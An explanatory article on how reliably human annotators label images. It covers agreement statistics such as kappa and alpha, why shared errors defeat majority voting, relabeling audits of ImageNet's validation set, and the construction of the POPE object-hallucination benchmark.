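# How reliable are human judges at deciding what an image contains?

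## Agreement, accuracy and the ways an image can be labeled

Image annotation means recording what a picture contains so that researchers can use the record to train or test a computer program. Annotators, whom researchers pay or recruit, labeled the photographs in ImageNet, whose best-known version has 1,000 categories, and in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They also judge the descriptions that AI systems write. How far anyone can rely on their answers depends on agreement and accuracy. Agreement is how often judges give the same answer. Accuracy is how often an answer matches a gold standard, meaning an answer established by a better method, such as asking an expert. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because judges can all give the same wrong answer. Statisticians often call agreement between raters "reliability" and a match with a gold standard "validity", the terms used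 in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

### Four questions about one photograph

One ImageNet photograph of a desk is labeled "computer mouse", and there is a mouse on the desk. When Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the photograph in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they recorded eight objects: the mouse, a space bar, the desk, a hooded sweatshirt, a keyboard, a cellular telephone, a T-shirt and a window shade. The original label was correct, but ImageNet gives each image only one label, and according to Volkov and colleagues, the search query used to find the image usually determined which one.

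"What does this picture contain?" therefore covers several different tasks. If the task is to name one object in a picture of a keyboard and a mouse, two annotators can give different answers and both be right. If the task is to list everything, annotators have to decide where to stop. Volkov's team first asked for every visible object and found that the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, since some objects spanned only a few dozen pixels and could be recognized only from their surroundings. The team then asked only for objects that stand out on first viewing.

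Confirming or denying a single object is a narrower task. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five annotators judged each image against up to eight candidate labels. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was there, "no" if they were 95% sure it was not, and "maybe" otherwise. The answers also depend on which labels are offered. ImageNet's original procedure asked people to validate one proposed label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) instead had annotators choose from a short list, because untrained people cannot sensibly pick from 1,000 categories, and asked for one label per distinct object. Someone who sees a sand-colored snake and is asked only whether it is a Saharan horned viper has little reason to say no. If "sidewinder" is also on the list, they have to decide between the two.

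Comparing two descriptions is a different kind of task. Suppose one description of the desk mentions a mouse, a keyboard and a phone, while another, better written, adds a cup of coffee that is not there. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as content that the image contradicts or does not support, so the cup is one. The definition concerns correctness, not coverage, so omitting the phone is not a hallucination. A judge picking the better description overall will probably weigh truth against fullness and style, and the recorded choice does not show how.

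Developers use all these answers to train vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In supervised training, they show the model a picture with a human label, answer or description and adjust the model to make that answer more probable, whether or not it is right. Later they often use preference pairs, which are two answers to the same image and question, marked to show which one a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score the preferred answer above the other, usually with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the vision-language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and uses the pairs to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected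 ones. Neither method, in its basic form, checks the preferred answer against the picture again after the judge has chosen it.

### Why judges disagree

Researchers have classified the causes of disagreement in several ways. Aroyo and Welty (2015) attribute it to the material, the guidelines and the annotator, and *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adopts their scheme for judgments about sentences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses much the same division and adds that the sources interact. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) identifies five sources, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation teams. Four causes account for most disagreement about what an image contains, and they are worth separating because they have different remedies.

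Sometimes an image lacks the information needed to label it. A shape on a distant road could be a car or a van, and judges cannot tell which, however carefully they look. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility, and their remedies are to process the data again or to filter it out. Asking more judges cannot supply the missing detail, but it does show how evenly people split. A dataset can then record a soft label (a probability for each answer) instead of a hard label (one answer, usually the majority's). Better instructions can only make judges record their uncertainty in the same way, by telling everyone to write "maybe".

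Other pictures are clear, but the category has no agreed boundary. *RePOPE* (2025), a relabeling of a benchmark about whether objects are present, classes a teddy bear as an ambiguous case of "bear". Volkov's annotators kept asking whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) points out that some countries distinguish sharply between cars and trucks and others do not, so "Is there a car in the image?" has no single answer when the vehicle is a truck. Adding more judges would only help estimate how popular each reading is. An instruction settles the question by convention. Agreement rises because everyone follows the same rule, but the next dataset could adopt the opposite one.

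These first two kinds of picture are both ambiguous images, meaning that careful, informed people can defend different answers. A judge who misses a phone, however, is wrong. The annotators and managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly attributed such errors to fatigue and to rules of thumb that replaced careful reading. These slips are more or less random, so extra judges will outvote them. Extra judges help much less when the problem is missing expertise. The snake in the ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" is a sidewinder, and the two species look nearly identical to non-experts. Volkov's team confirmed the identification by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Ten more non-experts would most likely have repeated the mistake, and Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert label beat the average of ten crowd labels on such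 fine-grained categories. Instructions could help only if they supply the missing knowledge, for example with a page of photographs showing the two snakes side by side.

Finally, judges who see the same thing may interpret the task differently. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, someone asked a model, in French, what a black sheep was doing, and the model answered that it was grazing with its head down. Three annotators marked the stretches of text that were hallucinated, and all three chose the label "invention". One marked four short stretches, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the whole answer. They all agreed that the answer contained a hallucination but disagreed about which words were at fault. Adding more judges would reproduce the same mixture of interpretations, while clearer instructions can remove much of it. The study's instructions already settled two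 such points. A factual claim that nobody could verify from the image counts as a hallucination, and a hedge such as "it looks like" does not.

Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which annotation managers treated all low-agreement answers as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Widespread disagreement more likely comes from a problem with the data or the instructions, in which case replacement annotators would disagree too. One simple way to check whether an answer was a slip is to ask the same person the same question some weeks later. A person who slipped will often change the answer, while someone with a settled reading of the category should repeat it. By a count that Harvey and colleagues cite, only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report such a test.

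### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of images on which two judges give the same answer. It can be high by chance alone. Two judges who never look at the pictures and each say "yes" at random 90% of the time will both say "yes" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images and both say "no" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that with a 95% to 5% split, chance alone produces 90.5% agreement, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than guessing.

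Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write A for observed agreement and E for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

For a yes/no question in which the judges say "yes" with frequencies p and q,

E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The numerator is how far the judges' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the two guessers, A and E are both 0.82, so kappa is 0.

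Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D/C

Here D is the observed disagreement and C is the disagreement that chance would produce. For two judges and a yes/no question, C = 2ym / (n(n − 1)), where y and m are the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers from both judges combined, and n is the total. *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers judge ten items and agree on six. Their 20 answers comprise 14 of one kind and 6 of the other, so D = 0.4, C = 0.442 and α = 0.095. The 60% agreement is barely better than the 56% that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa for the same ten items is 0.09.

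Alpha can be used with any number of judges and with missing ratings, which is useful when each annotator labels only some of the images. Fleiss' kappa also works with many judges but needs a complete set of ratings. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated 81 situations in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* and found almost no difference between the two measures on complete data. When they deleted half the ratings in three of those situations, Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% each time and alpha by less than 1%.

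Correcting for chance creates another problem, because the result then depends on how common the object is. Two judges who are each right on 90% of images, with independent errors, agree on 82% of images however common the object is. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the images contain the object but only 0.39 if nine in ten do, even though they judge equally well in both cases. Zapf and colleagues therefore advise caution with fixed cut-offs, such as the popular rule that a kappa above 0.6 is "substantial".

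Researchers also disagree about what chance means. In *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, Westover, Westover and Westover (2024) object that Cohen's formula treats judges as if they were always guessing. Their model assumes that judges get the easy cases right and toss a coin on the hard ones. The best estimate of chance agreement then equals the observed rate of disagreement, so 82% agreement yields a kappa of 0.78. This model describes people who look at the images reasonably well, but it describes the two guessers terribly. The same 82% agreement can thus yield a score anywhere from 0 to 0.78, and a published kappa is hard to interpret unless the share of "yes" answers is reported with it.

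### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement is easy to collect and accuracy is what most users of a dataset want, so it is tempting to calculate one from the other. Under strong assumptions this works. Suppose a yes/no question has a correct answer, each judge is right with probability a on every image, and the judges' errors are independent. Both are right with probability a². Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)², and since only two answers exist, two wrong judges have given the same one. So

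A = a² + (1 − a)²

and, solving for a,

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two judges agree 75% of the time, their accuracy is a = (1 + 0.707)/2, or about 85%. The equation's other solution, 15%, contradicts the assumption that judges do better than a coin toss. With hundreds of possible labels, two wrong judges seldom choose the same one, so agreement is close to a², and 75% agreement implies about 87% accuracy.

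This calculation already fails for the two guessers. They agree on 82% of images, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 90%, but if half the images contain the object, they are right exactly half the time. They guess separately, but both lean towards "yes", so they tend to be wrong together on the images where the answer is "no". Kappa is a safeguard in this case at least, since it comes out at 0.

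When something in an image misleads every judge, kappa can rise even though accuracy falls. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 images some feature fools all the judges, as the sidewinder fools non-experts, and that on the other 90 each judge is independently right 90% of the time. True accuracy is 81%. The judges agree on 83.8% of the images, including all ten misleading ones, and from this the formula gives an accuracy of 91%. If they say "yes" and "no" equally often, their kappa is 0.68. That is higher than the 0.64 calculated above for judges who saw no misleading images, even though those judges were right 90% of the time.

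A shared error is a mistake that many judges make for the same reason. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which scatters unpredictably across items, from systematic error, which pushes answers in a consistent direction. Chance-corrected measures deal with random error but, according to *Beyond correlation* (2024), are "not designed to detect" systematic error.

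Majority voting also fails to correct errors that most judges share. In the example with ten misleading images, a majority of five judges is right on 99% of the other 90, which raises overall accuracy from 81% to 89%. Adding more judges cannot raise it above 90%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured a similar effect by combining the votes of 15 AI models on legal questions. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Human judges may share errors to a lesser or greater degree than these models do, but shared errors limit a majority vote in the same way.

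How much sharing does it take to ruin the inference? Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the judges always fail together. The formula for a yes/no question becomes

A = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − r)

and an observed agreement of 75% fits all of the following:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of each judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
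| 0.4 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% |

If the correlation between judges' errors, r, is one half, judges who agree on three images in four may be no more accurate than a coin toss. We can't calculate r from agreement data alone, because we would need to know which answers were wrong.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy, provided that one judge's being right never makes another less likely to be right. Under that condition, if two judges are each right with probability a, both are right with probability at least a². They agree whenever both are right, so their rate of agreement is also at least a². Two equally accurate judges who agree on 75% of images can therefore each be right on at most 87%. For a large group, the upper limit on average accuracy is close to the square root of the average agreement between pairs.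 Low agreement on a question with one right answer proves that somebody is wrong. But agreement sets no minimum on accuracy, because judges can agree closely when nearly all of them are wrong, a situation Artstein and Poesio compare to two witnesses who share a prejudice.

Xu and colleagues also asked when a model's score against the annotators' majority label is a lower bound on its true accuracy. It is if, on the images where the majority is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. This is plausible for a model whose mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. But a model trained on the same annotators' labels may well have learned their errors too, and its score can then overstate its accuracy.

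## Audits that relabeled ImageNet

In a relabeling audit, researchers label an existing dataset again and count how many of the original labels were wrong. Since 2020, at least six teams have audited some or all of ImageNet's validation set, which contains 50,000 images. Researchers usually score models on this set because the labels of the official test set are secret. The teams' estimates of the share of wrong labels range from 6% to about 20%. The estimate from the most complete audit, from August 2026, is about 12%. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the teams counted as wrong, and some from the auditors' own mistakes.

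### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning. They searched the web for pictures of each category, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that workers saw each picture with the proposed category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, but no alternative labels. According to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), workers were told to accept pictures regardless of clutter or the number of objects shown, so that the dataset would be diverse.

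The procedure doesn't require anyone to identify the main object, so the desk photograph labeled "computer mouse" could just as correctly have been labeled "desk" if another search had found it. Something similar happened to 797 validation images that also appear, pixel for pixel, in ImageNet's training set. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that every one has a different label there. ImageNet's builders had apparently removed duplicates within each category but not between categories, which left only the copies whose labels differed, so these images don't show how often a second search would change a label. They do show that both labels can be right. When Vasudevan's team checked 331 of the training copies against a fuller list of what each photograph contains, 219 of the labels (66%) were correct.

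Annotators also accepted plausible but wrong labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* shows a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car". In some categories nearly every image is mislabeled. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to light a fire, but ImageNet's "sunglass" pictures show sunglasses, which already have their own category. All 50 validation images in the "canoe" category show kayaks. Kisel and colleagues point out that such errors come from how the dataset was built, so they are not random noise.

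Models can learn which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to record. Among ImageNet's "desktop computer" images, 87% also contain a monitor and 78% a keyboard, and both objects have their own categories. *Are we done with ImageNet?* calculates that a model that recognized every object and named one at random would match the official label on about 30% of these images. Two leading models of the time matched it on 71%.

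### Four audits from 2020 to 2024

The audits from these years are now mostly of historical interest because the models they used are long out of date, but researchers still quote their numbers.

The labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* are called ReaL, short for "Reassessed Labels". To generate candidate labels, the researchers tested 19 models on 256 images that five computer vision experts had labeled, and picked six. The six models' candidates included 97% of the experts' labels, but only 28% of the candidates were correct. When all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review, which settled half the dataset. Five raters judged each candidate label on the other 24,889 images, and a statistical method then estimated each rater's error rates and weighted the answers accordingly. For animals, the researchers added the original label as a sixth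 vote, because ImageNet's builders had drawn on expert websites.

This process gave labels to 46,837 images and left 3,163 with none. Among the images with a label, the original was one of the accepted answers 90.0% of the time. If the images without a label also count as failures, the original labels fail on 15.7% of the dataset. The weak point is the half of the images that nobody reviewed. If all six models had learned the same error from ImageNet's training labels, their predictions would have matched the wrong label, and it would have stayed.

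Northcutt and colleagues used software to choose which images people should recheck. Their method, confident learning, uses a model's estimate of how probable each category is for an image. It sets a threshold for each category, equal to the average probability that the model gives that category on images carrying its label. The method flags an image labeled "tick" if the model's probability for "scorpion" exceeds the scorpion threshold. It flagged 5,440 validation images. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each one next to sample pictures of both categories and said whether it showed the original label, the software's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted an error when fewer than three workers said the original label applied. By this rule, 2,916 labels were wrong, or 6% of the validation set.

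The 6% figure is a minimum, because nobody had checked the images that the software did not flag. The researchers therefore had experts review 1,934 images, about half of them flagged. The experts looked up unfamiliar categories and spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' five. At least two experts reviewed each image. They initially agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images, close to the workers' 42%, and in 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the validation set was unflagged, this adds about 14 percentage points to the original 6 and gives the widely quoted estimate of 20%.

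However, this estimate counts an image as an error even when it shows both the original category and the software's suggestion, so the photograph of the desk counts as mislabeled although there is a mouse on the desk. Such images made up 9.1 of the 16 percentage points among the unflagged images, and 597 of the 2,916 errors among the flagged ones. Without them the estimate falls to between 9% and 11%, which is close to what later auditors found. The exact figure depends on whether one uses the experts' or the workers' verdicts on the flagged images.

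Although the totals for workers and experts were similar, workers preferred the software's suggestion on flagged images more often than experts did (25% against 18%), and experts more often answered "neither" (11% against 6%). For example, one picture labeled "tick" shows a camel spider, which is neither a tick nor a scorpion, but the workers chose "scorpion", the only other label offered.

Vasudevan's team reviewed far fewer images, much more carefully. They started from 20,000 validation images that had been relabeled in an earlier study (Shankar et al., 2020). For each image, three experts had recorded every correct category among the predictions of about 70 models. A strong 2022 model gave an answer outside the recorded categories on 676 of these images. A panel of five reviewed all 676 and decided that in 298 cases (44%) the model was right, the answer was unclear or the label was at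 fault. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for what looked like an ordinary yellow car. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same car model and license plate design.

Whenever the panelists disagreed, they discussed the image before voting. Vasudevan and colleagues report that in quite a few cases one person had found evidence that nobody else had seen and that changed the result. If the five had voted separately, the others would have outvoted that person. The 44% covers only images on which a good model and the accepted labels disagreed, so it is not an error rate for ImageNet. The panel never saw images on which the model and the labels agreed and might both be wrong.

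The same study reports a rare measurement of human accuracy. On 1,000 images scored against the corrected labels, the best human labeler from Shankar's study named a correct category for 97.4%, and the best model did so for 98.6%. The person scored 99.0% on objects but only 95.4% on animals and other organisms.

Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to relabel four categories from the weasel family, with 50 validation images each. The original label was right for 68% of "mink", 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret", or 73 of the 200 images overall. Of the images labeled "black-footed ferret", 80% showed domestic ferrets. These four categories are probably among the worst in the dataset, so their error rate is a poor guide to the average. But they show that an error can run through an entire category if nobody involved knows the animals. The researchers observe that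 majority voting cannot detect errors that labelers share. The figure for "weasel" also depends on dialect, since Americans may use the word for the whole family, including minks and polecats.

### ReImageNet

The same research group in Prague then relabeled the entire validation set from scratch. Volkov and colleagues published the result, ReImageNet, in August 2026. They trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50. None specialized in wildlife, but some knew about dogs, cars or geology. The team divided the 1,000 categories into 97 groups of related ones so that annotators could keep in mind which ones were easily confused. For each category, an annotator first looked through all the images, consulted references such as iNaturalist (a site with expert-checked wildlife photographs), and wrote a working definition in a shared table. The annotator then drew a box around each object and named it.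 The team occasionally gave the same images to several annotators without telling them, and compared the answers.

By their count about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of images contain objects from more than one category and 3.8% contain nothing from any of the 1,000. The published counts show how the 12% comes about:

| What the annotators found | Images with a wrong original label |
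|---|---|
| One category, different from the label | 2,763 |
| Several categories, none matching the label | 1,387 |
| No ImageNet category at all | 1,886 |
| Total | 6,036 (12.1%) |

Nearly a third of the wrong labels are therefore on images for which ImageNet offers no right one.

The team gave up labeling every visible object because the results depended on how hard each annotator looked. Under that rule, annotators had labeled a minivan and a car wheel in a photograph labeled "balloon", and a T-shirt and a sock in one labeled "fountain". The new rule requires them to label at least the objects that a person notices within five seconds. This is more practical, but Volkov and colleagues still list "which objects to notice" among the remaining differences between annotators. They also attribute their high rate of images with several categories to the original rule.

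Volkov and colleagues also changed the definitions midway, because questions in the annotators' group chat and comparisons of their answers kept turning up cases that the guidelines did not cover. The category "ear, spike", for instance, officially means spikes of grain, but most of its pictures show corn. In such cases the team preferred to keep the pictures and rename the category to fit them. They had already published an analysis of ImageNet's faults, and they write that they were wrong to assume they could write reliable guidelines in advance and that trained annotators who talked to each other could handle whatever remained.

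The number of errors depends on choices like this. An auditor who follows the dictionary will count all 50 kayaks labeled "canoe" as errors, while one who renames the category "kayak" will count none. Renaming is reasonable if the goal is to learn whether the labels distinguish one group of pictures from another, but the dictionary is a better fit for someone who asks a vision-language model, in ordinary English, what is in a picture. The team acknowledges that a wrong entry in the shared table of definitions affects every image in the category.

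Because the guidelines changed during the work, the annotators began reviewing the images again using the final version. This second pass was still under way at publication, and the team expected it to make only minor changes.

### How far the auditors disagree

The audits differ most on how many images contain more than one category. Volkov and colleagues collected the figures, which look like five measurements of the same thing:

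| Audit | Images | Judges | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 flagged by software | Crowd workers | 11.0% |
| *Are we done with ImageNet?* | 50,000, half of them never reviewed | Crowd workers | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | Experts | 18.3% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | Crowd workers | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | Trained annotators | 33.3% |

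These rates measure different things. The 11.0% covers only the 597 flagged images in which workers saw both of the two categories offered, so it leaves out images that the software never flagged and those whose additional categories were not offered. ReaL kept the single original label for every image that raters did not review. Of the images they did review, about 29% had several labels, some of them because ImageNet has two names for one thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook". That is much closer to Volkov's 33.3%, although the reviewed images were those on which models had disagreed, so they were probably more crowded than average. The rate rises when auditors can choose from more categories or count smaller objects, so nobody can state a true rate without first setting both the list of categories and the minimum object size.

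Auditors also disagree about whether the original label is right, though this should be an easier question because it concerns only one category per image. Kisel and colleagues compared the audits available in 2024 and found that more than one study had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images. Only 33% of the validation images had identical labels in all the studies that reviewed them. This is a strict test, because two lists of labels differ if one omits a single object.

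Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, published in November, made a fairer comparison by asking only whether each audit accepts the original label. He left out the 2% of images on which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure. The other 48,912 divide as follows:

| | ReaL: label right | ReaL: label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ReImageNet: label right | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| ReImageNet: label wrong | 2,402 | 3,008 |

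The two audits agree on 86% of images, and most of that agreement is on labels that both accept. Random verdicts in the same proportions would agree on 77%, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.39. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one audit rejects, both reject 31%. Deleting the labels rejected by one audit would therefore remove a largely different set from deleting those rejected by the other.

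Part of the gap arises because ReaL's raters rejected every candidate on 6% of images, and Guo counts all of those as wrong labels, whereas ReImageNet's annotators could box any object they noticed. Differences in definitions presumably account for some of the rest. But if each label is either right or wrong, the upper limit that agreement sets on accuracy applies here too, under the same assumption as before, so at least one of the two audits is correct on no more than √0.86, or 93%, of images. That audit is wrong about at least 7% of labels, which is a large error when the rate being measured is only 11% or 12%. The total may still be about right, because wrongly accepted labels offset wrongly rejected ones, but the verdict on any particular disputed image is much less certain.

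### Images that every model gets wrong

When models do well on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the images that the models still get wrong. A model's answer also counts as wrong when the label is wrong, so this kind of selection might collect bad labels. Guo measured how badly it does so, using the relabeled validation set as a check. He ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and kept the images that all of them got wrong. There were 1,892, and ReImageNet has a definite verdict on 1,833. Of these, 61% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. (The 11.1% is lower than Volkov's 12% mainly because Guo leaves out the images on which the annotators were unsure.)

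The arithmetic is simple. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all images that pass the filter, and c the share of wrongly labeled images that pass it. The share of wrong labels among the images that pass is then

θ = πc / f

In this dataset, 11.1% of images are wrongly labeled, and all 66 classifiers fail on 3.7% of all images. Of the images that every classifier gets wrong, 61% are wrongly labeled. All 66 classifiers therefore fail on about one in five wrongly labeled images, but on fewer than one in fifty correctly labeled ones.

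The share of wrong labels is lower under milder filters. Among the images that one ordinary classifier gets wrong, it is 28%. Even under the strictest filter, most of the correctly labeled images are not what a test builder wants, because many show several objects and the models may have named a different one. Of the images for which all 66 classifiers miss the ImageNet label, only 11% have a correct label, show a single labeled object and get no correct answer from any classifier.

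The result also holds with corrected labels other than ReImageNet's. Judged against ReaL, 69% of the labels selected by the strictest filter are wrong. Guo applied the same filter to ImageNet-V2, a separate collection of 10,000 images for which another team had published corrected labels. There, 67% of the selected labels were wrong, compared with 12% in the whole collection.

Tests built from images that models get wrong vary in how many of their labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a well-known model failed to recognize in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half come from ImageNet, and by ReImageNet's labels, 32% of those have no correct answer among the ones the test accepts. For ImageNet-A, another test of this kind, Guo estimates the rate at 10%, no worse than in ImageNet itself. The rate may be lower because people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the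 filtering.

### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

Neither relabeling covers the other half of ImageNet-Hard, which includes sketches and photographs from other collections. Guo had one volunteer judge 200 of those images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer reached a decision on 143 and called 41% of the labels wrong. To check the volunteer's accuracy, Guo also mixed in 30 ImageNet images on which ReaL and ReImageNet agree, half with right labels and half with wrong ones. The volunteer never rejected a right label but accepted 4 (29%) of the 14 wrong ones they decided on.

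An auditor who overlooks wrong labels will report too few. Let p be the true share of wrong labels, m the share of wrong labels that the auditor misses and w the share of right labels that the auditor wrongly rejects. The auditor will report

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w

and solving for p gives

p = (q − w) / (1 − m − w)

With q = 0.41, m = 4/14 and w = 0, this is 0.41 / 0.714, so the volunteer's 41% implies that about 57% of the labels are wrong.

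The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of m, which rests on 14 images. If the volunteer had missed two of them, the corrected estimate would be 48%, and with six misses it would be 72%. Guo gives an interval of 40% to 90%. Two earlier audits agree on the check images, so these were probably easier than average, and the volunteer may have missed more among the sketches. On the other hand, if the volunteer had wrongly rejected even one of the 15 correct labels, the estimate would have fallen to 53%.

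Wrongly rejected labels distort an audit's error rate much more when most labels are right. Suppose an auditor of the whole validation set misses 29% of wrong labels, wrongly rejects 5% of right ones and reports an error rate of 11%. The true rate is then (0.11 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.29 − 0.05), or 9%. The auditor reports too many errors because there are so many right labels that the wrongly rejected ones outnumber the missed errors. It is therefore unsafe to assume that audits of ImageNet undercount errors.

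Guo's volunteer also answered some questions twice without being told they were repeats. The volunteer gave the same answer both times for all 12 images that they decided twice, but was right on only 86% of the check images. At least some of the mistakes were therefore probably ones the volunteer would make again, so repeating the question would not have exposed them.

### What corrected labels do to model scores

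Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the original labels and on the new ones, counting an answer as correct if it names any category in the image:

| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (vision-language) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 (vision-language) | 69.5% | 74.9% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (vision-language) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.1 |
| DINOv3 (supervised) | 86.5% | 87.7% | 1.2 |
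| EVA-02 (supervised) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.05 |

The supervised models learned from ImageNet's training labels, while the vision-language models gave free-form answers, which the researchers matched to a category. None of the supervised models gained more than 1.2 points. Three other models, which match pictures to short texts, gained between 2 and 3 points.

Supervised models gain little because they have learned some of ImageNet's errors, and the points they lose on those images cancel much of what they gain elsewhere. On the 4,150 images that have a wrong original label but do contain some ImageNet category, EVA-02 names a correct one about 34% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 44%, although EVA-02 is far ahead on the dataset as a whole. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021. On 1,428 images for which crowd workers agreed on a different label, the model that ranked first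 of 34 by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the last-ranked model rose to first. Over the full validation set, the corrections barely changed the ranking.

A model's score can depend more on who corrected the labels than on whether they were corrected. Volkov's team also scored EVA-02 on the labels from earlier audits. It reached 96.3% on Shankar's 20,000 images and 84.7% on the 10,000 from *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. With ReImageNet's labels, it scored 91.2% and 91.0% on the same two sets, so differences between the images don't explain the gap of nearly 12 points. Differences of a point or two between leading models mean little when scores vary this much depending on which group of careful people labeled the images.

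### Do model suggestions steer the auditors?

All the large audits relied on models to some extent. ReaL's raters could accept only categories that came from a model or the original label. Northcutt's workers chose between the original label and a model's alternative. Vasudevan's panel saw the model's prediction and its confidence. ReImageNet's annotators had boxes from an object detector and a list of 20 categories from another model, each with sample pictures. If people tend to go along with suggestions, the "corrected" labels will lean towards the models' predictions, and models will look more accurate than they are. The same bias would inflate Guo's 61%, since every classifier's prediction on those images differs from the original label.

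Volkov and colleagues partly concede the point. They made the suggestions optional and did not tell annotators which model had produced them, but they write that the predictions "may still nudge annotators towards certain labels". They defend the practice by arguing that suggestions help people notice objects they would otherwise miss, and that people and models together label better than either alone. On difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they accepted its answer only about half the time. This shows that they didn't simply defer to the model, but not whether they accepted its other answers on the evidence or because a model had proposed them.

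ReImageNet avoids one bias of the earlier audits, because its annotators looked at all 50,000 images, including those on which models and the original label agree. But in the second pass, annotators saw suggestions from multimodal language models, the kind of model that gained 5 to 6 points from the new labels. Some of that gain could come from annotators accepting suggestions from similar models. It could equally well arise because the models never learned ImageNet's mistakes, and the published scores fit both explanations. Hiding the suggestions for a random sample of images and comparing the labels would show how much of the gain is due to them.

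## Audits of whether an object is present

To test whether a vision-language model describes pictures accurately, researchers usually ask it about one object at a time, for example "Is there a carrot in the image?" A model that answers "yes" when there is no carrot has hallucinated. The standard test of this kind is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which takes its correct answers from the human labels in COCO. Neuhaus and Hein checked those answers in April 2025 and found that, of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% should have been labeled "no" and another 13.8% had no clear answer.

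### How POPE builds its questions

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) designed POPE, presented in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, to replace an older method of measuring hallucination. The older method asked a model to describe an image and counted the objects in the description that COCO does not list. Its scores depended heavily on how the request was worded. When asked for "a short caption", 10.5% of the objects LLaVA mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 18.8% when asked for "a brief description". POPE's yes/no questions gave LLaVA nearly the same score in four different wordings. This is weak evidence that POPE is stable, because LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions, and a model that always answers "yes" gets the same score however the question is worded.

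A better argument for asking models yes/no questions about objects is that their answers match their captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445, and five of them appeared in its captions.

POPE has six yes-or-no questions about each of 500 COCO images. Three are about categories that COCO's annotators labeled in the image, so the expected answer is "yes", and three are about categories they did not label, so the expected answer is "no". The test's three versions differ only in how the unlabeled categories are chosen. In the random version, they are chosen at random. In the popular version, they are the three that are most common in the dataset as a whole. In the adversarial version, they are the three that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture, so a photograph of a dining table is likely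 to come with a question about chairs. All three versions share the same 1,500 "yes" questions, and each has 1,500 "no" questions.

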